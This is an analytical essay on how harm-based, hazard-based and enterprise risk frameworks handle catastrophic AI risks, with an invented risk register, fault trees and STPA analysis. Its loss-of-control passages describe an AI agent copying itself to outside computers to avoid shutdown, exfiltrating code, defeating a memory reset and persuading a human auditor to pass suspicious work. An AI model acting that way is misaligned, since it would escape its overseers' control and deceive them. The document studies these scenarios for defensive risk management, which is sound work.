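# Catastrophic and low-probability AI risks under harm-based, hazard-based and enterprise risk management

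## Three definitions of AI risk and three kinds of catastrophe

AI risk management means identifying how AI systems could cause harm, judging how likely and serious that harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Companies that build or deploy AI models do this work, and regulators and outside reviewers check the results. They have borrowed many of their methods from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and corporate governance, which define risk differently.

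The differences between the definitions matter a good deal for an event that could kill a million people and may never happen, because the definition determines whose losses count and which responses count as addressing them. The differences rarely matter for a billing error or a leaked address.

In the harm-based framing of AI risk, analysts list the ways AI can hurt individuals, groups, society and the environment. In the hazard-based framing, they look for sources of harm in a system and trace how each could lead to an accident or attack. In the enterprise framing, managers treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on their organisation's own objectives.

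The three definitions give different starting points for assessing a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) that might help someone make a biological weapon. A harm-based analyst starts with the people who could fall ill. A hazard-based engineer starts with the information the model can provide and traces how it could reach an attacker and then lead to a victim being harmed. A corporate risk officer starts with the company, including its lawsuits and its chances of staying in business.

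### What the standards mean by risk

The harm-based and hazard-based framings can share one definition of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a "potential source of harm". For example, high voltage in a bare cable is a hazard, a worker standing next to the cable is in a hazardous situation, touching it is a hazardous event, and the resulting burn is the harm. Harm-based analysis starts with the burn, while hazard-based analysis starts with the cable.

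ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly identical words (European Commission, *Article 3*), so this is also the legal definition for AI developers in Europe.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard numbered ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad, so the definition covers a product that sells twice as well as planned as well as a product recall. It does not require anyone to be hurt, and harm to strangers enters the calculation only if the organisation has made public safety one of its objectives. The comment period on a committee draft of the third edition has closed, so the wording could still change.

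The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on both traditions for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that it published in January 2023 and is now revising. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's section on basic terms, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST took from ISO 31000 the idea that consequences can be positive as well as negative. For negative consequences, it adapted a White House budget office circular that defines risk as a function of the magnitude and likelihood of harm.

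NIST lists individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet as those who can suffer harm. This is broader than Guide 51, and the company is only one of many possible victims. But NIST also wants organisations to handle AI risks within their broader enterprise risk management, alongside cybersecurity and privacy, and lets them set their own risk tolerance. A company that follows the AI RMF therefore considers harm to the whole of society, but its own executives make the final decisions.

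### The steps of an assessment

Procedures differ less than definitions. ISO 31000 and the safety standards take an assessor through much the same sequence, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, used to organise their review of the field:

1. **Scope.** The assessor settles which system and which uses to examine, and the criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable.
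2. **Identification.** The assessor lists what could go wrong, from what source and with what consequences.
3. **Analysis.** The assessor estimates how likely each item is and how bad it would be.
4. **Evaluation.** The assessor compares the estimates with the criteria.
5. **Treatment.** The organisation acts on the risks that fail the comparison, and then assesses them again.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) arranges similar work under four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other functions depend on. Under Map, organisations establish what a system is for, whom it could affect and what its impacts might be. Under Measure, they test and track the risks identified under Map, with or without numbers. Under Manage, they rank those risks, respond to them, recover from incidents and, in some cases, stop development. The functions do not correspond exactly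 to the five steps. For instance, NIST puts a first estimate of likelihood and magnitude under Map, and lets organisations perform the functions in any order once governance is in place.

The last step is where the safety and enterprise traditions part ways. Among the possible responses under Manage, NIST lists mitigating a risk, transferring it, avoiding it and accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues leave transfer and acceptance out of what they call mitigation, on the ground that neither one reduces harm. If a developer insures itself against a disaster, the insurer bears the cost and the same people die. If an executive signs a form accepting the risk, nothing changes outside the building. (An insurer might insist on precautions before it sells the policy, and those could save lives, but then it is the precautions that reduce the harm.)

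Guide 51 ranks the measures that reduce risk. Safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. Acceptance still applies to the risk that remains, which the guide calls tolerable if it is at a level that people accept "based on the current values of society". Ziosi and colleagues keep ISO 31000's sequence of steps but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, since it is meant for settings where the main objective is to protect human life. That seems the right choice for catastrophic risks, because a purely corporate reading would let a developer treat a risk as dealt with by buying insurance.

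### Three kinds of catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Each group includes extreme cases.

**Loss of control** means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep working there after its operators try to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction.

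There is no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared those in circulation and found that they diverge on basic points. Some authors hold that control is lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily imply that. Some have only superintelligent systems in mind, and others any sufficiently capable machine. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

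- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

They place events on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The distinction is useful, but their chart of 12 scenarios cannot test it because they used economic impact as a stand-in for both.

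People can readily stop a deviation, so it would not count as loss of control in the sense used here. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites cases in which frontier models crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. Those cases look like deviations, so while they are good evidence that models can get past their intended limits, they are weak evidence about whether people could lose the means to stop the models.

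**Mass-casualty misuse** means people using AI to kill or injure very many others. For example, someone without laboratory training might rely on a model's help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results don't show that the models would give such help, but they remove the grounds for assuming that they wouldn't.

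The terms used in product safety also fit this sort of misuse poorly. Guide 51 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it ties to readily predictable human behaviour, and its example users are children, older people and people with disabilities. A person who sets out to kill strangers, and who will look for ways around any safeguard, poses a different problem from these users.

**Societal-scale harm** means damage to institutions, infrastructure or a whole population, whether it happens suddenly or builds up over time. In a sudden case, one AI supplier could fail and stop payments at dozens of banks on the same morning. The World Internet Conference cites a similar warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The board found that a small number of companies supply the chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative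 AI, with few alternatives.

Accumulated harm is harder to see. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% within months after AI support was introduced. Across a whole health system, a decline like that could injure many patients without any single event to investigate. Bengio and colleagues consider it still highly speculative that losses of skill and judgement build up into wider social damage.

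Some of this falls outside Guide 51's definition of harm. An election whose result nobody trusts, for example, involves neither injury nor property damage. The AI Act has a separate category, systemic risk, for risks that the most capable general-purpose models could pose to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in Recital 110 include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" more narrowly, for effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

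The three kinds of catastrophe overlap. An attack that killed a million people would be both misuse and a societal-scale harm, and a loss of control that killed as many would also be a societal-scale harm.

### Why rare and severe are separate properties

Guide 51 treats severity and probability as separate elements of risk. Neither can be inferred from the other, though people often conflate "catastrophic" with "unlikely". A fault that takes a chatbot offline for one minute every ten years is rare and trivial, while a gradual loss of diagnostic skill across a health system could be both serious and fairly likely. Tail risk covers only events that are both very unlikely and very damaging.

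The distinction matters for loss of control, which many people would class as a tail risk without much thought. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, because AI capabilities will keep growing and commercial and strategic pressure will put AI systems into sensitive settings with broad permissions. Either a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction could then cause a loss of control, and solving alignment would address only the first. They offer no numerical probability, and their argument depends on those pressures continuing. Reviewers who agree that loss of control would be severe could therefore still disagree about its probability. One who finds the argument persuasive would call it likely over a long enough period, while one who does not could give it a tiny probability.

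### An example register

A risk register is a list of identified risks with their ratings, owners and planned responses. Ziosi and colleagues add that it should record its scope, assumptions, methods of identification and any changes over time. The register below is for an imaginary AI company with $50 billion in assets. Its numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

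| Entry | What happens | How often | Loss when it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyday bad advice from the company's model | 1 million cases a year | $1,000 per case | $1 billion |
| B | An AI-assisted attack that kills 1 million people | 1 in 10,000 per year | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| C | Loss of control | Disputed: from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 per year | $10 trillion (assumed) | From $10 million to $100 billion |

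The expected loss is the probability, or the number of cases, multiplied by the loss. In entry B, a million deaths at an assumed $10 million per life are a loss of $10 trillion, which is 200 times everything the company owns. At an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Entry C uses the same loss to keep the comparison simple, but loss of control could range from a bounded event to human extinction. Societal-scale harm has no separate entry, though B and C would both be examples of it.

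A and B have the same expected loss, but A's annual loss is far more predictable. If the cases in A are independent of one another, their number will vary by about 1,000 from year to year, so the annual loss stays within a few million dollars of $1 billion. The company can watch that loss, budget for it and check whether a fix has worked. B costs nothing in nearly every year. The chance of a century without an attack is about 99%, and the company would learn very little from such a century about whether 1 in 10,000 was the right figure. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the annual loss varies around its average, is about $1 million for A and about $100 billion for B.

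C, loss of control, raises a different difficulty because estimates of its probability run a hundredfold in either direction from 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000 it would match B exactly. At the low end its expected loss is a hundredth of A's, and at the high end it is a hundred times A's. Two reviewers could agree about every other number in the register and still rank C at opposite ends of the list.

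## Listing harms to people and deciding which come first

In the harm-based framing, an assessor builds a register in four steps: choosing a taxonomy of harms, naming the groups who could suffer each one, recording the impacts, and ranking the entries. The choice of taxonomy affects all the later steps, because a harm that fits none of its categories is easy to overlook.

### Choosing a taxonomy

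In a figure in the AI RMF, NIST sorts example harms by who or what suffers them: people, organisations or ecosystems. Harms to people include lost civil liberties, discrimination against a group and damage to democratic participation. NIST uses "ecosystems" broadly, to cover the global financial system as well as the natural environment, so an assessor could list a payment failure at dozens of banks there. An engineered pandemic is harder to place, because the nearest heading is harm to a person's physical safety, which doesn't distinguish one death from a million.

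NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, is more specific. A profile is a document that adapts the AI RMF to one technology, sector or use. This one covers generative AI and defines twelve risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false output that a model presents with confidence
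- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on AI
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which covers problems with suppliers' data and parts

CBRN comes first only because the list is alphabetical. The list also mixes harms with hazards, since NIST labels some risks by their outcome and others by their source. Discrimination is a harm, but information about a pathogen injures nobody by itself, so in Guide 51's terms it is a hazard.

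The AI Risk Repository is a much larger collection, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain with colleagues elsewhere. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database had about 770 risks in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). It grew because the researchers added more frameworks, so its growth reflects how much people have written about AI risk rather than how dangerous AI has become.

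The 2024 edition of Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* includes a breakdown by domain. The researchers updated the paper in 2025, when the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
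| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |

The newer edition reports some of the same measures of causes and coverage as the earlier one, and none differs by more than two percentage points, so the shares by domain have probably changed little.

### Affected groups and impacts

Using the taxonomy, the assessor lists the people who could suffer each harm. For entry A in the example register, everyday bad advice, these are the users who follow the advice and anyone who depends on them. For entry B, the AI-assisted attack, they are the people it kills, their families and the health workers who treat the injured. For entry C, loss of control, it is hard to name a group that is safe. NIST warns that the people an AI system harms are not always its direct users. This is especially true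 of B, where possibly none of the million victims ever used the company's model, so a register compiled from customer complaints would miss them.

The assessor then records the impacts, which requires a baseline. NIST notes in the profile that harm is relative to some scenario that the AI system makes worse. In the example, if half of the AI-assisted attackers would have succeeded without AI, only half of B's expected loss, or $500 million a year, is attributable to AI.

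Comparisons with a baseline can become outdated quickly. In July 2024, NIST compared language models with search engines for biological threats and cited research in which the models gave minimal extra help. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues reported, several developers could no longer rule out meaningful help. A company that had copied the 2024 finding into its risk register and never updated it would soon have been relying on a rating that its own tests no longer supported.

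### Whether the lists leave out catastrophes

Some critics argue that harm lists spread attention over many diffuse harms at the expense of rare catastrophes. This argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the lists omit catastrophes, that they give every harm equal weight, and that staff divide their time according to the number of entries.

The claim about omission is wrong as a description of the whole literature. In the 2025 breakdown by Slattery and colleagues, 57% of the documents covered the subdomain of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Only two of the 24 subdomains, unfair discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in more documents. Toxic content appeared in 33%. AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, which is one route to loss of control, appeared in 48%.

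Slattery and colleagues found that individual frameworks cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20. A company that adopts a single framework therefore has a fair chance of adopting one with no entry for mass harm or misalignment.

AI 600-1 lists twelve risks, including CBRN weapons but not AI systems acting outside human direction, because NIST restricted the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. NIST suggests that organisations could group the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and societal risks. Its examples of malfunctions include confabulation and harmful bias but not loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues classify as a malfunction.

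The rule makes sense for most products because it stops a list from filling up with guesswork. It works badly for loss of control, where the evidence needed to justify an entry could be the disaster itself. NIST allows new risks to be added in later updates, which partly solves this problem. The breaches of test environments that the World Internet Conference cites seem to be enough to justify an entry for milder forms of loss of control.

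Harm lists also tend to focus on risks that arise late in a model's life. About 62% of the risks in the repository arise after deployment and 13% before it, and Slattery and colleagues caution that too much focus on deployed systems could obscure threats from development. This matters little for everyday bad advice, which can mislead people only once they use the model. But a loss of control could begin during training or testing, before there are any users to list as an affected group.

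### Ranking the entries

An unranked list assigns no weights to its entries, so whoever uses it has to rank them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or how they interact. But they suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and a company that did only that would give plagiarism the same weight as pandemics. NIST suggests going further, by allocating resources according to the severity and likelihood of the impacts.

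The example register shows how much depends on the method:

| Entry | Flat list | Ranked by expected loss per year | Ranked by severity of one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday bad advice | One of three | $1 billion, tied with B | $1,000, last |
| B: AI-assisted attack | One of three | $1 billion, tied with A | $10 trillion, tied for first with C |
| C: loss of control | One of three | $10 million to $100 billion, so anywhere from last to first | $10 trillion, tied for first with B |

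Each ranking has defects. Ranking by expected loss treats a predictable annual cost as equal to a small chance of a million deaths, and it does not determine where C ranks. Ranking by severity leaves out probability, so an equally severe event with a one-in-a-trillion chance would rank beside B. It also counts only a single $1,000 case of A, although A costs people $1 billion every year.

For catastrophic risks, it seems best to use severity to decide which entries get a detailed analysis, and to bring in expected loss afterwards. The probabilities of B and C are little more than guesses until someone has done that analysis, and a company that ranked by expected loss from the start could drop C on the strength of a guess. (Anthony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a scale for rating impacts.)

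NIST's own emphasis has shifted. In December 2021, it published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* to gather comments before drafting the framework. The paper described effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as a particular challenge. For possible catastrophes, it proposed considering an emphasis on the aggregate risk from low-probability, high-consequence effects, along with the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned.

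The framework's 2023 section on framing risk no longer includes the advice about aggregate risk. NIST instead tells organisations to prioritise according to "the assessed risk level and potential impact" of an AI system, and to deal most urgently with the risks they judge highest. The same section calls for development and deployment to cease safely where catastrophic risks are present. An organisation that gave enough weight to potential impact could still put B first, but the absence of the advice about aggregate risk can change a ranking.

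If the company replaces B with ten entries, one for each of ten kinds of attack, and gives each a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, the total danger stays the same. But each entry's expected loss is only $100 million a year, a tenth of A's, so a ranking by assessed risk now puts all ten below A, everyday bad advice. An assessor who follows the 2021 advice adds the ten together before comparing them with A, which restores the tie. In 2025 the US government called for the AI RMF to be revised, and the revision would be an opportunity to put that advice back.

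In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues made the fullest attempt to rank the repository's risks. They asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see one another's answers and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), where 5 meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

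The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments add no new AI safeguards. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems) tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49. The experts estimated their chances of catastrophe at 21.5% and 16.6%, respectively. The rest of the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information.

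The order of the risks is useful evidence that a harm-based list can keep catastrophes prominent once someone ranks it. The percentages are harder to use because one expert might have been thinking of a market crash and another of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and in the example register a million deaths are valued at 100 times the financial loss needed for the same rating. Even with practical mitigations in place, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that the top level is too broad to separate an event like B from a very expensive accident.

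The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding up the percentages would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. An assessor should not copy them into the probability column for B or C.

### Attention and staff time

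The claim that staff time follows the number of entries matters most in practice but has the least evidence. It would be worrying if true, because a company that divided a team of 60 evenly among the twelve risks in AI 600-1 would have five people on intellectual property and five on CBRN weapons. Dividing effort in proportion to each risk's number of entries in the repository would be worse. Toxic content makes up 8% of the entries and competitive dynamics about 1%, so toxic content would get about eight times the effort, even though only competitive dynamics reached the experts' top five for severity.

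The available surveys do not show whether companies behave this way. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson presented his MIT team's review of 13,000 public documents from more than 150 companies. The team checked which of the 24 risks each company had publicly responded to, and Thompson said that what companies do privately is a gap still to be filled. A company that discusses cyberattacks in a paragraph of its annual report could have a large department working on them or no one at all.

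Thomson Reuters reports that a study by its charitable foundation and UNESCO, based on public information about nearly 3,000 companies, found that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments. Some companies may conduct assessments without publishing them. If the figure is roughly right, though, most companies have the more basic problem of lacking a systematic list for their staff to follow. The study covers 11 industry sectors, so it is a weak guide to the few companies that build frontier models.

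In a survey in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), 33% of respondents named the AI RMF as an influence in 2025. This suggests that organisations consult the framework, but it doesn't show how they then divide their effort. None of these studies reports hours or budgets for each risk, so the claim about staff time remains a conjecture. Developers could help settle it by publishing how many people work on each entry in their risk registers.

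In public debate, critics often make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, replies that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to put B on the register, but it doesn't settle how much of a fixed budget should move from A to B.

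Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' complaint on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 from the US in Study 1, 1,500 each from the US and the UK in Study 2, and 4,800 from the US in Study 3. One group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have, although not every study included all three questions.

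The existential headlines did make people more inclined to think AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on their ratings of immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted P = 0.00) | Up 0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.37) | Up 0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |
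| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.051) | Up 0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 favours the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Their results are good evidence against a large and immediate effect, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming news coverage, because participants read five headlines once.

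The experiments also can't show what happens inside a company. A survey participant can rate every risk at 9 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a company that moves an engineer from privacy to biosecurity has one fewer engineer working on privacy. Executives may also have to follow the law or their customers' demands, regardless of their own worries. And Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophes reduces attention to everyday harms, which is the reverse of the criticism made of harm lists.

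### Who bears the harm, and harm without an accident

One advantage of a harm-based register is that it shows when the people making a decision are not the people at risk. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because those best placed to reduce a risk may not be the ones who suffer from it. In the example, the register counts all of B's victims, even if none of them is a customer or shareholder.

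A list of harms can also include damage that builds up without any single accident. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that destroys or permanently cripples civilisation. An accumulative risk consists of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock.

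Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose influence step by step. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces more and more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to correct them. This could happen without any AI system seizing control. Both papers offer arguments about what could happen, not measurements, so they give better grounds for adding a harm to the register than for assigning it a probability.

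A harm-based assessor can make such an entry without waiting for an accident. The repository already has a subdomain for loss of human agency and autonomy, and in the 2025 breakdown by Slattery and colleagues, a third of the documents covered it. NIST also recognises in AI 600-1 that some risks develop over long periods, such as the effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions.

A single company's register will still tend to understate harm of this kind. If a hundred companies each cause 1% of a decline in human influence, each can truthfully record a small impact, and the total appears in none of their registers. The people closest to each step may even benefit from it. When a company replaces its call centre with an AI system, its customers may get quicker and cheaper service and would then have no reason to report a harm.

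## Building accident and misuse scenarios by hazard analysis

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a harm could happen and where someone could stop it. They do this by building scenarios, which are chains of events that connect a source of harm to the people it injures. A list of harms can include an AI-assisted attack that might kill a million people, but it doesn't show the steps leading to the attack. The main techniques differ in what the engineer has to know at the start: the system's parts, a bad outcome, a trigger, or who controls what.

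### Parts, outcomes and triggers

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's parts, asks how each one could fail and records what each failure would do to the rest of the system. For example, a filter that screens users' requests to an AI service could let a dangerous request through, block a harmless one or stop running, each with different effects. FMEA works well for equipment whose parts engineers already understand. It is weaker on combinations of failures, because the analyst examines one part at a time.

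A fault tree begins with a known bad outcome, the top event, and the analyst works backwards to its causes. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle fault trees, traces the technique to Bell Laboratories in 1962. Boeing later developed it for aerospace, and it now has an international standard, IEC 61025. The analyst connects causes through logic gates. An AND gate means the outcome requires all the causes beneath it, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

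For entry B in the example register, the top event is an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. The attacker must want to kill on that scale, get useful help from the company's model, have the practical means to use that help, and escape detection. All four conditions go under an AND gate. The help could come from the public model, if its safeguards fail, or from a stolen copy, so these two sources go under an OR gate.

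The analyst can then identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as the tree's critical failure pathways. This tree has two, one through the public model and one through the stolen copy. Better safeguards on the public model would not block the route through the stolen copy, but catching the attacker would block both. The harm-based entry for B lists only victims, so it does not show these routes or what would block them.

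The AND and OR gates in a tree need to be grouped clearly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It connects convincing fakes, failed detection, targeted delivery and amplification by recommendation algorithms using ANDs and ORs without grouping them. On the usual reading, amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election, even if there were no fakes. The example is only a short illustration, but a company that made the same mistake in a real assessment could spend its money on the wrong safeguard.

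An event tree instead works forward from a known trigger, such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor, and branches on whether each safeguard succeeds or fails. For entry C, loss of control, the trigger could be an AI agent that starts copying itself to an outside computer. The branches would then be whether the monitoring system flags the copying, whether staff act in time, and whether the shutdown works. Each step happens only if the one before it succeeds, so the tree has four outcomes, and the company contains the agent in just one of them. Analysts can put probabilities on the branches of either kind of tree, though estimating them is a separate problem when the event has never happened.

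In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered all three techniques for a study of AI coding agents inside a frontier developer. They decided against them, arguing that the techniques trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and so miss dangers that arise when parts interact. They add that a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. The first objection is a little too strong for fault trees, since an analyst can enter a misunderstanding between two teams as a cause. But a fault tree does not help the analyst think of that misunderstanding in the first place.

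### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, producing a false touchdown signal. The computer was programmed to disable the thruster after touchdown, so it disabled it while the craft was still in the air, and the craft crashed. An engineer who checked the legs, the sensor and the computer separately might have passed all three.

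System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a technique for finding accidents of this sort as well as ordinary breakdowns. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives instructions to some process, receives feedback from it and has to keep it within safe limits. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give practical directions for the method, which has four steps:

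1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst names the outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running up.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst asks how giving it, or failing to give it, could create a hazard.
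4. **Causal scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might act in that way, or why a correct instruction might have no effect.

"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than in Guide 51, where dangerous knowledge inside a model would count as one. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In this example, the hazard would be public access to a model whose safeguards are too weak to contain the dangerous knowledge. The STPA definition is more useful to a manager, because a company that can't remove the knowledge can still strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model.

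### An STPA pass on approving a release

Suppose the company in the example register analyses how it approves new models. The loss is entry B, a million deaths in an AI-assisted attack, and the hazard is a public model with safeguards too weak for its capabilities. In the control structure, executives set rules for a release committee, which instructs a deployment team to make the model public. Test results and reports of misuse go back to the committee.

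Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. (This is Steve Barrett, not Anthony Barrett of Berkeley.) Applied to the instruction "approve the release", they give:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The committee refuses an update that repairs a weak safeguard, so the weaker version stays in use |
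| Given when it should not be | The committee approves a model whose safeguards are too weak |
| Given at the wrong time | The committee approves the model before the testers have finished |
| In force for the wrong length of time | The approval still applies after engineers connect the model to new tools that make it more capable |

The refused update is easy to overlook, since people tend to assume that saying no is the safe choice.

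The last row is a good example for the fourth step because it can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. The testers report accurately on the model, and the committee approves it on good evidence. Six months later, another team connects it to new tools. The committee's rules require a review of every new model, but this model isn't new, so nobody tells the committee. The public now has a more capable system than the one the testers examined. The analysis suggests that an approval should lapse when the model's capabilities change, and that a named person should have the authority to withdraw it.

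Real developers may have a similar gap. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the controls of a generic frontier developer from laws, system cards and published safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found a named controller with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. They also could not find who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risk or ordering a pause. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities without saying so publicly, but an outside reviewer can't check that.

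### What STPA found in an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can plan and run experiments, read and write code, and use the web, but the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The danger is that the agent will send secret code outside the company. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

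Mylius identified six losses, worked from a list of 18 hazards, and followed one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps, studying four unsafe control actions in detail. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because important research is under way, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the system orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a software bug makes the reset ineffective and nothing checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious.

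Ordinary software testing could find the bug. The other two scenarios depend on who has authority over whom and on how well an auditor can resist persuasion, so a developer that tested only the model would probably miss them.

The study is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that a longer analysis found more. Mylius did not have a second team analyse the same system with a different technique, and accepts that another systematic approach might reach similar results. The analysis also relied on a published description of the system, whereas a working company would have extra safeguards and probably extra weaknesses.

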